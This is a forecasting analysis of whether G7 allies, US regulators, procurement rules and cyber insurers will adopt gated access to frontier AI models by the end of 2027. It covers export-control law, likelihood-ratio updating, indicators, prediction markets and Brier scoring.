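The Commerce Department based the June directive on two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use the second provision against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

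The government also had to assume that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. The Harvard Law Review essay sets out why that is doubtful:

- Export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreign person, but someone who sends a prompt receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code.
- Commerce could reply that foreign companies can train a copy on enough answers, a practice called distillation.
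- The rules already exempt compiled software given to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's position plausible on narrower grounds. Export law clearly applies to the weights and might apply to particular answers that help someone build a controlled hacking tool. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff.

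No court has settled whether the directive exceeded the government's statutory powers. The legal start-up Legion made that argument in a lawsuit but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

Free speech is the other possible limit. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption code online. It held that source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before publication. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then changed the rules. In April 2000 a second appeals court also held that source code is protected.

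Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, because engineers discuss algorithms with one another, whereas weights only instruct a machine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which brought one of the encryption challenges, argues that restricting access to models raises the same speech concerns. The question is open, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

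Licensing could survive even if courts treat models as speech. Mark and Scher list the safeguards courts look for: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The unpublished American framework would struggle to meet the first, since its key terms are not clearly defined. Mark and Scher also expect courts to require a new statute before an agency can run a general approval system, because judges are reluctant to find such broad powers in old laws.

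Judges can act quickly, as when one paused Trump's WeChat order on free-speech grounds in September 2020, about six weeks after he signed it. But the Bernstein, WeChat and Legion cases all ended without a final ruling because the government changed or withdrew the measure first. Lawsuits are therefore more likely to win concessions from officials than to set a precedent against gates. They also threaten government release gates more than a developer's own user gate, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies.

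### Lost customers and new governments

After the June directive, the research firm Gartner told clients that for the first time a government had blocked an AI model they were already using, and that it would probably happen again. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports this and quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who thinks Chinese open models will be an attractive backup for some uses. Leicht doubts this will worry the administration much, because no other country comes close to the United States in data centres or chips.

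Not all developers oppose government gates. Days before the directive, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Encryption companies were more united against the export rules.

Fear of falling behind China has already affected American policy. Trump postponed an earlier version of the June order because he did not want to endanger the American lead, and the version he signed was slimmer.

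A new president cannot take office before January 2029, so a change of government in Washington is unlikely to affect this forecast. A change is more likely among the allies, since France elects a president in April 2027 and Italy must hold a general election by the end of that year. A new government could drop a gate or introduce one. In Washington, the greater risk is that the current administration changes its priorities. It has already withdrawn one set of controls and then imposed stricter ones.

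The table gives the estimated chance that the US government stops asking developers to delay new frontier models or limit them to approved users. Each percentage is the chance that this happens mainly because of the listed pressure.

| Pressure | Decisions it has already changed | Estimated chance that it ends the American gates by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models and competition with China | Trump postponed and slimmed down the June order | 10% |
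| Change of government or priorities | Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule; revocation of the TikTok and WeChat orders | 7% |
| Lost customers and foreign complaints | Contributed to withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule | 5% |
| Courts | Pause of the WeChat order; none on AI models | 3% |

Together these give a 25% chance. This outcome would be hard to observe, because officials who never published the framework could stop using it without an announcement.

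### After a serious incident

A serious incident would usually increase support for gated access, but the terrorist attacks of September 2001 did not bring back encryption controls. Senator Judd Gregg called for new ones within weeks, found no support in the administration or Congress, and gave up. Investigators had no evidence that encryption had helped the attackers, and strong encryption was already widely used. But after the anthrax letters that autumn, Congress tightened the pathogen rules because someone had used a listed agent.

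The effect of an AI incident would likewise depend on which model the attackers used. If they had used a gated model through a stolen account, governments could respond with stricter vetting, and officials who wanted to drop the gate would have to wait. If they had used a model that anyone could download, vetting American companies' customers would seem irrelevant, and governments might turn to the companies that host open models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published if they apply at the right chokepoints. A rule that let cloud companies run such models only for vetted customers would be a new user gate, but it would not count toward the G7 question if it covered only Chinese models.

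## Leading indicators and how much each should move the forecast

*Leading indicators* are observable events that tend to come before adoption and change its probability, such as a draft contract clause, a consultation paper or a job advertisement for someone to vet users. They are less dramatic than a serious incident but will occur more often. A useful indicator is early, public and much more common when adoption follows than when it doesn't. Ministers may discuss access to models for months before they sign anything, but forecasters can't see those talks. Speeches are early and public, but ministers praise many ideas that they never put into law.

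### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* measures how many times more often an indicator appears before an adoption than when none follows:

> likelihood ratio = P(indicator appears, given adoption) ÷ P(indicator appears, given no adoption)

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

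> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The forecast for the G7 question is about 10% after allowing for reversals, or odds of 1 to 9. It would rise to 40% if, by the end of June 2027, Washington published criteria for foreign trusted partners that required each government to vet its own users. As a rough judgment, such criteria would appear by then in 30% of the cases in which the question resolves Yes and 5% of those in which it resolves No. That gives a likelihood ratio of 6, which changes the odds to 6 to 9.

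If June passes without any criteria, the likelihood ratio is 70% ÷ 95%, or 0.74, and the forecast falls from 10% to 7.6%. A forecaster who would raise the estimate if the criteria appeared has to lower it if they don't, usually by much less. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, should equal the original 10%. The criteria have a 7.5% chance of appearing, and 7.5% of 40% plus 92.5% of 7.6% is 10%.

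An indicator's likelihood ratio depends on when the indicator appears. A British consultation on user vetting in March 2027 would leave time for a rule by December. A consultation that opened in November would make it less likely that Britain had a gate in force by the deadline, because ministers rarely adopt a rule while they are still consulting on it. Evidence about one government should change that government's probability first. A likelihood ratio of 4 would raise Britain's probability from 10% to 31%, but the probability for the G7 question would rise by less because a second government also has to act.

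There are too few cases of gated access to calculate these ratios from data, but research on American laws and regulations gives some idea of their size.

### Copied wording

If one government's draft repeats another's text, the two drafts probably deal with the same policy. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues tested this in *Text as Policy* (2018) on about 500,000 bills from American state legislatures, using an algorithm that biologists developed to match genetic sequences. The algorithm adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and returns the stretch of text with the highest score, so two passages can match even when one names a different state. They also reduced the scores of common legal phrases, such as the formula that opens a bill.

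They then checked the scores against the National Conference of State Legislatures' lists of bills on the same subject. Only about 6% of the pairs of bills they tested came from the same list. Pairs that scored above 100 usually did, but most pairs from the same list scored lower. Shared wording is therefore good evidence of a shared policy, but different wording is only weak evidence against one. States that habitually followed one another's policies also had about 46% more text in common.

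Shared wording does not show who influenced whom. Most studies of diffusion record only whether a state adopted a policy, as an LSE (2015) blog post on model legislation points out, so they miss bills that interest groups wrote. A newspaper investigation described in the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* found at least 10,000 state bills between 2010 and 2018 that were copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them became law. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the newspapers counted only bills that scored at least 80 out of 100 for similarity, and estimated that another 10,000 with lower scores were probably copies too.

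About 21% of the copied bills passed, while the median American legislature enacted 19.5% of its bills in 2026 (van Erven, 2026, *2026 State Session Recap Report*). The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that copied wording is better evidence of where a bill came from than of whether it will pass.

AI guidance for schools has spread in a similar way. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Some states had reproduced a template from the non-profit TeachAI almost word for word, and 78% of the documents cited TeachAI. Only 61 of the thousands of references were to other states, mostly early movers such as Oregon and Washington. Someone comparing two near-identical documents could easily conclude that one state had copied the other, when both had copied TeachAI. OpenAI's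 and Anthropic's published access terms could become a similar common source for gated access.

Memon and colleagues also distinguish referring to another state from explicitly adopting its material, as when Wisconsin presents material as "borrowed from" Washington. An explicit adoption should move the forecast more than a reference. Copying by a well-staffed body should also move it more than copying by a poorly staffed one, since Gray and colleagues (2018) found that less professional legislatures copy more text from earlier adopters.

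It also matters which clause a government copies. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that Connecticut took only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York laws on frontier models and left out risk assessments and incident reports. Some matches are only standard wording, such as the definition that appears in most opioid bills, as the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* warns. For gated access, the informative match would be in the criteria for who passes the check.

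### Changes in the public argument

Debate about a policy can change before a government adopts it. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2018) sorted more than 52,000 newspaper paragraphs about smoking restrictions into twelve topics. The paragraphs covered 49 states from 1996 to 2013. For each state, they compared the topics with what share of the states it usually follows had already restricted smoking.

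As that share rose, newspapers wrote less about bars and restaurants, whose owners had feared losing customers, and more about enforcement and casinos. Studies had found little harm to restaurants but often some harm to casinos, so the shift looks like learning. Coverage of health and individual freedom hardly changed. Gilardi and colleagues had expected these moral arguments to fade as the policy became normal, which would have been a sign of emulation.

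The study used adoptions to predict arguments, so it provides no likelihood ratio for predicting adoptions from arguments. It can still help a forecaster identify a mechanism of spread. If Canadian officials stopped arguing about whether vetting would hurt companies and began asking how Washington handles wrongly refused applicants, they would probably be learning from the American experience with gated access. A debate still about sovereignty would be little evidence of such learning.

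### How often proposals become law

A bill or consultation is easy to find, but proposals differ enormously in how often they succeed.

| Type of proposal | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Measures introduced in Congress, 2023–24 | 1.4% |
| State bills that could affect private companies' AI, 2025 | About 9% |
| All state AI bills, 2025 | 12% |
| All bills in the median legislature, 2026 | 19.5% |
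| Rules proposed by the Interior Department, 1976–90 | About 88% |

LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* counts 275 completed measures out of 19,315 in Congress. For state AI legislation, FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills, and MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144 laws from 1,208 bills. Only 28 of those laws placed specific mandates on private developers or deployers. The number of bills alone is therefore a poor indicator. Lawmakers introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), but broad AI frameworks lost ground.

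How much a bill's introduction should move the forecast also depends on the state. Van Erven found that California enacted 34.6% of its bills, New York 8.9%, and Minnesota 1.1%. These rates include many uncontroversial bills, so a bill to gate access would do worse in all three states, but its introduction in California would still deserve more attention than in Minnesota.

In Congress, a low pass rate understates the influence of individual bills. Wilkerson and Smith point out that the few bills that become law often include text from other bills. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act could therefore become law as part of an annual defence act even if the bill itself never reached a vote.

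Federal rules are the opposite case, because most proposals become final but many of their provisions do not. Leahey compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* and found that only 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. The share was about 57% for the Treasury and 19% for the Interior Department. Leahey matched wording rather than meaning, so some obligations probably survived in different words. If GSA added a gate to its draft AI clause, the clause would have about a 60% chance of being in force by the deadline. With a one-in-three chance that the gate survived the drafting, the chance of a gate being in force by then would be about 20%.

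Agencies are supposed to list coming rules in the public Unified Agenda. Nou and Stiglitz compared the agenda with three decades of published rules and found substantial under-reporting. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that no rule is coming. Agencies may also withdraw pending proposals after an election. Between 1983 and 2003, certain agencies withdrew more proposed rules after control of Congress changed than after a new president took office. Control of Congress changes again in January 2027.

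### Indicators for each venue

The likelihood ratios and lead times below are judgments, informed by the evidence above and the adoption dates in earlier sections. The last column gives the chance that no qualifying gate follows by the end of 2027, starting from the earlier estimate for each venue and rounded to the nearest five points. The rows for a single ally start from Britain's 10%.

| Venue | Indicator | Where to look | Usual lead time | Mechanism it signals | Likelihood ratio | How often it misleads |
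|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 question | US trusted-partner criteria that require vetting | White House and Commerce Department | 3–9 months | Coercion | 6 | 60% |
| G7 question | Serious incident involving a frontier model | Company disclosures, cyber agencies | Days to 6 months | Common shock | 10 | 45% |
| One ally | Consultation on vetting users, by mid-2027 | Ministry websites | 6–18 months | Learning or coercion | 4 | 70% |
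| One ally | Jobs or budget for vetting staff | Civil service vacancies, budget papers | 3–12 months | Any, but empty emulation is unlikely | 3 | 75% |
| One ally | Official paper cites a foreign gate | Consultations, committee reports | 1–2 years | Learning or emulation | 1.5 | 85% |
| One ally | Agreement between testing institutes | Institutes' websites | Over a year | Learning | 1.2 | 90% |
| US bank agencies | Proposed rule that gates a model | Federal Register | Over 15 months | Learning or common shock | 1.5 | 95% |
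| US states | Bill that copies a gate's wording | Bill trackers | 3–12 months | Emulation | 2 | 90% |
| Procurement | Draft clause that gates a model | GSA website, Federal Register | 3–18 months | Common shock | 3 | 70% |
| Insurance | Model wording that requires vetting or a named test | Verisk, Lloyd's, state filings | 6–18 months | Competition | 4 | 65% |

The ratio for an incident comes from the earlier shared-shock calculation, in which an incident raised the chance of at least two adoptions from about 12% to 58%. The ratio would be much lower if the attackers had used an open-weight model.

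At the pace of the bank agencies' incident-reporting rule, a proposal made in 2027 would mostly raise the forecast for 2028. This makes the bank row look odd, since a proposed rule is normally strong evidence that a regulator intends to act. Agreements between testing institutes score low because most place no condition on customers.

### Counting the same news several times

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose three newspapers report the American criteria from the earlier example, all relying on the same announcement. The right forecast is still 40%, but a forecaster who applied the ratio of 6 three times would multiply the odds by 216 and raise the forecast from 10% to 96%.

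The Accord's deadlines were repeated this way in December. Semafor reported them first, citing an administration official, and the White House posted them on X that evening. Stan (2026) then combined the two in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. The White House post made Semafor's report more certain, but all three sources described the same event.

Connected events are harder to handle because the forecaster has to ask how much more often the second event would occur before a Yes than before a No, given that the first has already happened. If Washington published its criteria and Britain then opened a consultation that cited them, the consultation would be partly a consequence of the criteria. Suppose the consultation would have a ratio of 2 for the G7 question on its own, but only 1.3 once the criteria were known. Multiplying 6 by 2 would put the forecast at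 57%, while multiplying 6 by 1.3 would put it at 46%.

Forecasters can also double-count news that the starting estimate already includes. The 12% starting estimate for procurement accounts for the Pentagon's AI security framework, so a routine announcement that work on the framework continues should not change it.

### Dates to watch in 2027

The first two dates come from the Accord, which creates no gate, so the details of what the companies announce matter more than whether they meet the deadlines. If every company simply names an auditor, the forecast should not move, because the companies have already promised to do so. An auditor with the power to delay a release should move it, since a government buyer could then require the audit in a contract. If several companies missed the deadline and the White House did nothing, the pledges would look weaker as a basis for any later rule.

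If the minimum standards due a month later required user vetting, insurers and purchasers could copy the wording, but only if companies published the standards.

The White House task force then reaches the end of the 120 days that began when it adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. A finding that gates had reduced hacking would be the first official evidence that other governments could learn from.

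All changes in the table are estimates and apply to the figure from earlier sections. A forecaster should update that figure after every event.

| Date | Event | Outcome that would raise a forecast | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Accord companies due to hire auditors, form safety teams and announce roadmaps | An auditor can hold up a release: procurement 12% → 21% | All comply without that: no change. Several miss it without consequence: procurement 12% → 10% |
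| 31 January 2027 | Accord companies due to have minimum standards and aim for a board review | Published standards require user vetting: insurance 12% → 17% | Standards stay private: no change |
| 12 February | Task force's 120 days end | It proposes that allies vet users: G7 question 10% → 40% | It proposes nothing for allies: 10% → 9% |
| 30 April | Nearly four months into the new Congress | A committee approves emergency powers over models: federal statute 10% → 18% | Nobody has reintroduced the FRONTIER Act: 10% → 6% |
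| 30 June | Most state legislatures have finished | One chamber passes a gate: states 6% → 20% | No state has considered one: 6% → 4% |
| 30 September | Three months remain | One ally has a gate in force and a second has set a date before the deadline: G7 question 10% → 70% | None of the six has published a draft or agreement: 10% → 3% |
| 2 December | EU duties for high-risk AI systems begin | None | No change, because the duties do not gate the underlying model |

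The September entry is likely to matter most. The final column shows how much the forecast should fall if nothing happens, even though newspapers won't report that six governments have published nothing.

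## A worked forecast, and how to score it

The G7 question has an estimated 6% chance of resolving Yes, with a plausible range of 3% to 18%. A Yes requires at least two of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan to have gated access in force at the end of 2027, with proof available by 31 May 2028. Every percentage below is also an estimate based on the figures already worked out, unless attributed to a study, a market or another forecaster.

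### The G7 question from start to finish

| Step | Forecast after the step | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Six governments deciding separately | 8% | Huawei exclusions, halved, then lowered for six months without an adoption |
| A possible shared shock | 12% | Judgment that a serious incident has a one-in-five chance |
| An EU measure counts only once | 9% | Estimates for the EU and its members |
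| Reversals | 7% | Repeal rates of earlier restrictions |
| Indicators seen by December 2026 | 7% | Judgment on five developments |
| Agreements that stay secret | 6% | Judgment that 85% of Yes outcomes could be proved in time |

The EU step corrects for the links between the governments. The chance of an EU-wide gate is about 6%, and France, Germany and Italy each have about a 3% chance of acting alone, so about two-thirds of each country's chance comes from an EU-wide gate. If all of it did, the 12% would fall to 7%. Weighting the 7% by two-thirds and the 12% by one-third gives about 9%.

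The mechanisms of diffusion do not justify changing the forecast further. Competition discourages new gates, as does the lack of results to learn from. Emulation mostly produces statements that don't count toward resolving the question, and there is no public evidence that Washington makes an ally's access depend on vetting.

Five developments during 2026 bear on the forecast, but they nearly cancel out.

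| Development | Likelihood ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, November | 1.1 | Four of the six promised to apply safety standards, but no check on access |
| San Francisco Declaration, November | 1.1 | Britain and Japan joined a group that will discuss protecting sensitive technology |
| Britain's proposed power to inspect foreign AI companies, October | 1.1 | It would make a later gate easier to run |
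| Britain's refusal to legislate on frontier AI | 0.9 | It leaves only measures that need no new act |
| Washington's opposition to restrictions by other governments | 0.85 | It makes release gates abroad more costly |

The ratios multiply to about 1.02. Britain's parliamentary calendar supports the 0.9. The current session opened on 13 May 2026 and should last until summer 2027, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026), so a new AI bill would probably have to wait for the next session and is very unlikely to be in force by December. The last ratio is based partly on Trump's remark that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, reported in Kommersant's article on the dispute over British testing, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

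The other news does not justify adjusting the forecast. British testers regained access to unreleased models, but this changed no customer's access, and China's draft export controls probably had domestic causes. In October Anthropic was privately circulating a bill that would let Washington block a model only if it risked more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), relaying a Politico report. The bill is relevant to the chance of a federal statute, estimated at 10%, but not to what allies do.

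The secrecy step is small because most Yes outcomes would follow a serious incident, after which governments usually want voters to see them act. Agreements with Washington or a developer over access are easier to hide.

The range comes from the choice of reference class. Starting from the rate at which countries copied the pathogen rules and applying the same later steps gives about 3%, while starting from the full Huawei rate gives about 18%. A forecaster who rejects halving the Huawei rate should therefore be nearer 18% than 6%.

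The separate estimates for each government offer a rough check. They were 10% for Britain, 7% for Japan, 5% for Canada, 6% for the EU as a single body, and 3% each for France, Germany and Italy acting alone. If these seven decisions were independent, the chance of at least two would be 5%. Allowing for a serious incident that would multiply each government's chance in the same proportion as before raises this to 9%, or 6% after allowing for reversals and secrecy. The two methods agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both assume the same one-in-five chance of an incident.

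The 2027 calendar of indicators started from 10%, the forecast before the corrections for the EU and for secrecy. With the same likelihood ratios and the corrected forecast of 6%, American criteria that required allies to vet their users would raise the forecast to about 28%, and a September without any draft or agreement would lower it to about 2%.

### The other three questions

| Question | Forecast | Assumption that matters most | Forecast if the assumption is wrong |
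|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of seven US regulators has a published gate | 8% | Bank supervisors would answer a serious incident with a published gate one time in five | 14% if they would do so one time in two |
| A standard GSA or Department of War clause gates a frontier model | 12% | The Pentagon's AI security framework has a fair chance of producing such a clause in 2027 | 7% if the framework slips to 2028 |
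| One of the ten largest US cyber insurers makes cover depend on a gate | 12% | A named test of the customer's AI system counts as a safeguard | 3% if only the vetting of users counts |

The insurance forecast already allows for policy wording that never becomes public. The regulators' rules and the standard clauses would be public by definition, and few agencies would repeal either within months of adopting it.

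### How the four questions depend on one another

A serious attack would pressure allies, bank supervisors and the Pentagon at once. A free model as capable as the gated ones would weaken the case for vetting everywhere. The scenarios below are mutually exclusive, and the last row is the average weighted by their probabilities.

| Scenario, by the end of 2027 | Chance | G7 | US regulators | Procurement | Insurance |
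|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious attack or break-in involving a frontier model | 20% | 23% | 24% | 24% | 13% |
| No such incident, but a model anyone can download matches the gated ones | 15% | 1% | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Neither | 65% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 12% |

The 23% in the first row averages two cases. If the attackers had used a gated model through a stolen account, the chance of at least two allied gates might be 35%. If they had used a model that anyone can download, it might be 11%, because vetting would then look pointless. The forecast for insurers hardly changes in any scenario, since they would probably respond to a large loss by excluding such losses from cover.

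The likelihood ratio for an incident is also lower than the 10 calculated from the starting estimate. It is about 5 using the figures in the table, because some emergency orders would lapse before the deadline, some agreements would stay secret, and a few allies might adopt gates without any incident.

The links between the questions matter most for extreme outcomes. Multiplying the forecasts for the three government questions (G7, regulator and procurement) gives a 0.06% chance that all three resolve Yes. The scenarios give about 0.3%, almost five times as much. The chance that at least one of the four questions resolves Yes is about 31%, close to the 33% it would be if the questions were independent.

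### Public forecasts and market prices

No public forecast found so far covers any of these four questions. The nearest ones concern formal American law. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers 2026. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* settles the same way and reprints the rules. Under those rules, access controls and limits on deployment count if they depend on a model's general capability, but procurement does not count. Two real-money exchanges run similar questions about bills. Kalshi's appears in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* and has broader rules, under which a ban on some uses of chatbots would count.

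Other questions extend further into the future. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) covers the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* covers development rather than release. Iqbal's *Forecasting Dashboard* gives one person's estimate for the G7.

| Event | Source | Date | Probability |
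|---|---|---|---|
| US statute or executive order on AI safety in 2026 | Metaculus | Late July 2026 | 21% |
| The same event | Manifold | May 2026 | 26% |
| US law regulating AI in 2026 | Kalshi, via Solflare | March 2026 | 32% |
| Formal US veto over deployment before 2028 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 10% |
| US mandate for AI safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 25% |
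| US licence to develop frontier models by 2028 | Manifold | April 2026 | 44% |
| At least one G7 country requires capability tests before deployment by the end of 2028 | Iqbal | 2026 | 33% |

The 21% forecast is surprisingly low, given that Washington had delayed or restricted three models only weeks earlier. Forecasters probably kept it low because the export directive was neither a statute nor an executive order, and the June order made its review voluntary. Public questions like this one cover formal law, so they can miss gates that officials create by letter or request.

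Iqbal's 33% is roughly compatible with the figures here. The chance that at least one of the six allied governments adopts a gate by the end of 2027 is about 25%, before adjusting for reversals and secrecy. Iqbal's question runs a year longer and includes the United States, but it requires mandatory testing, which is harder to adopt than vetting.

Thinly traded markets need particular caution. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed a price of 9% on the exchange Polymarket in early June 2026, after $99,000 of total trading. About a week later, CoinRithm's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed the same market at 35%, with $14 traded in a day. That 35% was only the midpoint between buyers' bids of 20 cents and sellers' offers of 50 cents. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* describes the same weakness in Kalshi's early Covid markets,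 which averaged $8,000 each. One was priced at a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain threshold, and they passed it a week later as the Omicron variant spread.

An expert panel gives reasons for its forecasts, which can be more useful than a price from a thinly traded market. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, participants who expected governments to restrict model releases early cited Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and the EU's powers under Article 93. Those who expected restrictions late argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its publication. DNA screening supports the late group's view, since governments were slow to act where suppliers already checked their customers.

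### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened:

> Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of a Yes is 6%, a forecast of 6% has an expected score of 0.056, while a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.114.

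If the procurement question resolved Yes and the others No, the four forecasts would score as follows.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 6% | No | 0.004 |
| US regulators | 8% | No | 0.006 |
| Procurement | 12% | Yes | 0.774 |
| Insurance | 12% | No | 0.014 |
| Average | | | 0.200 |

Someone who put 0% on all four questions would score 0.25 if one resolved Yes. But if all four resolved No, which should happen about two-thirds of the time, that person would score a perfect 0, against 0.010 for the forecasts in the table. Four questions about unlikely events are therefore too few to distinguish a careful forecaster from someone who always answers 0%.

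More questions help, especially ones that resolve sooner and more often. A forecaster could ask whether each of the six governments will reach each of the first three rungs of the adoption ladder, which makes eighteen questions. They overlap, so they carry less information than eighteen unrelated ones, but several would probably resolve Yes.

The comparison also needs a benchmark, and the simplest is the unadjusted base rate, which is 8% for the G7 question. If the adjusted forecasts do no better than that over many questions, the adjustments added nothing. A market price can also serve as a benchmark, but only if enough people trade. If Congress passes no qualifying AI bill by 31 December 2026, Polymarket's 9% will score 0.008 and its 35% will score 0.12. Thin trading may explain most of the difference between the two prices.

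Forecasters should revise after a listed indicator appears, after a date passes without one, and otherwise about once a month, since the chance shrinks as time runs out. Many platforms average the score over every day a question is open, so an early revision affects the score more than a late one. Suppose someone keeps the G7 forecast at 6% for half the period and then moves to 28%. If the question resolves Yes, their average score is 0.70, compared with 0.88 for someone who stayed at 6%. If it resolves No, the revision raises the average only slightly, from 0.004 to 0.04.

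Each entry in the record should hold:

- the date, the probability and the exact wording of the question
- the reference class and the alternatives considered
- the likelihood ratio applied to each piece of news, and the news already counted
- the observation that would lower or raise the forecast next

A trader's log on the Manifold market contains an example of such an entry. In May 2026 the trader recorded raising the estimate from 12% to 45% because the White House was studying a system to vet new models. The trader also wrote that the estimate should fall towards 25% if the White House had shelved the study by September without a successor. The weak point was that the 45% came from an AI model with web search. The order that Trump signed in June was voluntary, and the Metaculus forecast stood at 21% in late July.

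### How accurate forecasters have been

Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, found that on average they did worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Forecasters picked for their past accuracy, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, do better, but subject knowledge alone gives no clear advantage. In 2022 a tournament on catastrophic risks brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

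There is much less evidence on regulation. Connor and Clauset's models of which state policies would go national did only slightly better than always predicting that none would. Someone forecasting the spread of gated access should expect to beat the base rate modestly at best.

AI systems have improved quickly on general forecasting questions. In a Metaculus tournament on events from January to May 2026, a team of the best bots finished 1.25 points behind a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 shared questions, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot, and the bots did somewhat worse on yes-or-no questions than on numerical ones.

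Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from markets and forecasting platforms. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them.

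Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI in the spring. Its *Not So Fast* adds that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The company has a commercial interest, but independent figures support its point about copying market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entrants on the same benchmark and found that none reliably beat the market price it had received, though the superforecasters' median came close.

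We can learn little from those results about gated access, where AI systems have no active market to copy. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) is a closer test because it blocked prediction-market sites. It posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 to AI agents that could search only material published before that date. On the 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the leading agents matched the market. Across all 287, the best agent scored about 0.17, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

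Research helped the agents least on geopolitics, where on average it barely improved accuracy or lowered it, plausibly because the published material was mostly commentary and competing predictions. In the cases Wang and colleagues traced, several agents trusted a specific unofficial report over a newer official statement. Someone using an AI system to follow gated access should check both official statements and unofficial reports, since American officials have contradicted one another about whether they approve releases.

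*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, identifies habits associated with good results among bots. Of the 15 best prize-winners in the autumn 2025 tournament, 40% rigorously calculated base rates, compared with 7% of the lower half of the winners. Most winners also combined several forecasts. These are correlations among a few dozen bots, but human forecasters can easily adopt both habits by writing down a base rate first and averaging it with independent estimates from two or three colleagues.

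### Common errors and how they show

Forecasters who update on speeches treat announcements as adoptions. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, and the King's Speech that year repeated the promise in weaker form. In May 2026 the government still had not introduced a bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. A forecaster making this error will have a record in which the probability rises with each speech and never falls. Every entry in the record should name the rung on the adoption ladder that the news reached and, for a binding rule, the date it takes effect.

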